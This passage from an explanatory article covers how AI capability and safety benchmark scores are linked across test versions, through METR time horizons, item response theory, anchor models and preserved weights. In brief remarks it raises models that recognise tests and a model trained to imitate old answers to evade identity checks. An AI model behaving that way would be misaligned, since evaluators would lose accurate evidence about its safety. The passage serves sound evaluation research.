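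The stitched scale has some support from outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with METR time horizons to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. On the remaining models, capability explained 85% of the variance. But some scores didn't fit a single scale. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images. The scale also probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model still scores near zero on them. Epoch AI has used the index to test whether progress has accelerated, and says the main limit on that analysis is the lack of benchmarks that span enough releases.

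### METR's second scale

METR had to link its own results when it changed its tasks. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it also moved to different testing software. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. In minutes, some of the results were:

| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
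| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

With METR's new set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon went from 16 times that of the 1106 version of GPT-4 to 59 times, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress over the same period looked faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepts a slight change in what it is estimating to get a better set of tasks.

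METR had changed both the tasks and the software, so it needed extra runs to separate their effects. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall changes.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether a constant shift links the two sets of horizons. Using seven models with both measurements, Costa plotted the logarithm of the new horizon against the logarithm of the old one. A constant shift would give a slope of 1, but the slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), which a single anchor model could not have revealed. At that slope, a horizon four times another model's on the old scale would be about 5.3 times as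 long on the new one.

Seven models are still too few to link the scores precisely. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would require 31 models. The slope can also depend on the units. For six models tested on both the MMLU knowledge test and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in plain percentages. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning, so the two tests may not measure exactly the same thing.

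The scale can change even when the tasks stay the same. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had reduced recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides both sets of estimates and raw data, so outsiders can recalculate the trend after such a correction. They can't do this for a safety score if the developer has published only a percentage.

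### Is safety a single trait?

Stitching assumes that one number can summarise each model. This simplification works fairly well for capability, because a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming too. But safety scores can move in opposite directions. Making a model refuse more often usually improves its score on harmful requests and worsens its score on harmless ones.

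*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked for a common trait in eight safety benchmarks, using responses from 192 models to estimate each model's level on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47% of the variance in those levels, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they say they can't clearly decide between two and three.

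Models' levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a correlation of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. If evaluators combined all eight benchmarks into one scale, a model's place on it would depend heavily on how many tests of each kind they happened to include.

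The third factor is less convincing because it is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching. Their scores may correlate partly because of this shared scoring method, rather than because the benchmarks measure the same behaviour.

The one-parameter model also failed on all eight benchmarks. It assumes that every item separates safer models from less safe ones equally sharply, but the sharpness varied by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. This matters for equating because, if the new test is sharper than the old one, the shift in log-odds will be different for a very safe model than for an average one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore used a two-parameter model, which gives each item its own slope.

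Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, chose the one-parameter model for the opposite reason. When it holds, differences in difficulty between items don't depend on which suitable group of AI models took them, and richer statistical models weaken this property. The researchers had nine reference models answer each item 40 times and used the results to assign each item a fixed difficulty. A new AI model then takes items from this bank, and evaluators estimate only that model's level. They can add harder items later by first giving them to the same nine reference models.

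This is close to what a long-running safety score needs, and Wang and colleagues sensibly keep separate scales for refusing harmful requests and for needless refusals. But the scale is dependable only for new models whose level lies within the range of the original nine models. It also may not suit other tests, because the one-parameter model clearly failed on the eight benchmarks. An evaluator can check whether it suits a particular test by estimating the difficulties separately from two groups of models and comparing the results.

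*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a study of six safety benchmarks, gives two more reasons for caution. Item difficulties depend on which models were tested, so difficulties estimated from 2024's models may not suit those of 2026. Even resistance to attacks may involve more than one trait, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. When a new version of a test adds a different type of attack, the resulting shift in scores may therefore depend on how each developer trained its model.

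Spagliardi and colleagues also found that item response models can spread out scores near the ceiling. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, 67 of 77 models were safe more than 95% of the time, but their estimated levels ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Estimates at the top of that range may be imprecise, because a score of 99.9% on 1,000 prompts means a single failure, and one more or one fewer could change the estimate a lot.

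Of these three safety studies, only the one by Wang and colleagues built a scale that evaluators can extend with new items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues used item response theory mainly to interpret and shorten tests. For safety behaviour, rerunning older models still gives better evidence than equating scores. If evaluators equate scores, they should keep a separate scale for each kind of behaviour. They also need to check that new models don't recognise the test more often than the anchor models did, because no shift in difficulty can correct for that.

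### Keeping old models and their answers

Some of the 19 models METR left out were no longer publicly available, so it could not rerun them. Others needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools, or had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR carried its old estimates into the new trend. It ran o1-preview and a version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before they were withdrawn. Any developer could likewise run a model on the next version of each safety test before retiring the model, if the new version is ready in time.

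Preserving a model's parameters, or weights, would remove the deadline. Evaluators could then test the old model with attacks that nobody had thought of when it was current, and choose anchors that cover a wide range of safety levels. The developer would also have to keep the system prompt, filters and serving software, or the rerun would test a different product. Instead of publishing the weights, the developer could run new tests on request, but outsiders would then need some way to confirm that it was running the right model.

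Yu and colleagues recommend recording a checksum of the weights, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Evaluators without access to the file can compare new responses with stored ones instead. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues resent 500 selected items to 16 models on a commercial service, compared the answers with earlier ones, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An evaluator could use this method to check that an anchor model hasn't changed before linking other scores to it, though it might miss a model trained to imitate the old answers.

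Logs cost less to keep than a working model, and more detailed logs allow better comparisons. If the logs contain complete responses, a new judge can rescore them. If they contain only a verdict for each item, evaluators can still equate scores through anchor items, but the old judge's mistakes remain. If they contain only an overall percentage, evaluators are limited to the crude calculation that put model B at 7%, which works only if another model was run on both tests.

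Models with downloadable weights make convenient anchors because no company can withdraw every copy. Costa proposes retesting a fixed panel of them, but none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample had a METR time horizon. The best open models are also some months behind the leading closed ones, so a panel of only open models may not reach the top of the scale. Otherwise, a large panel is practical for refusal tests because each item needs only a short response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 models, more than the 31 that Costa estimates are needed.
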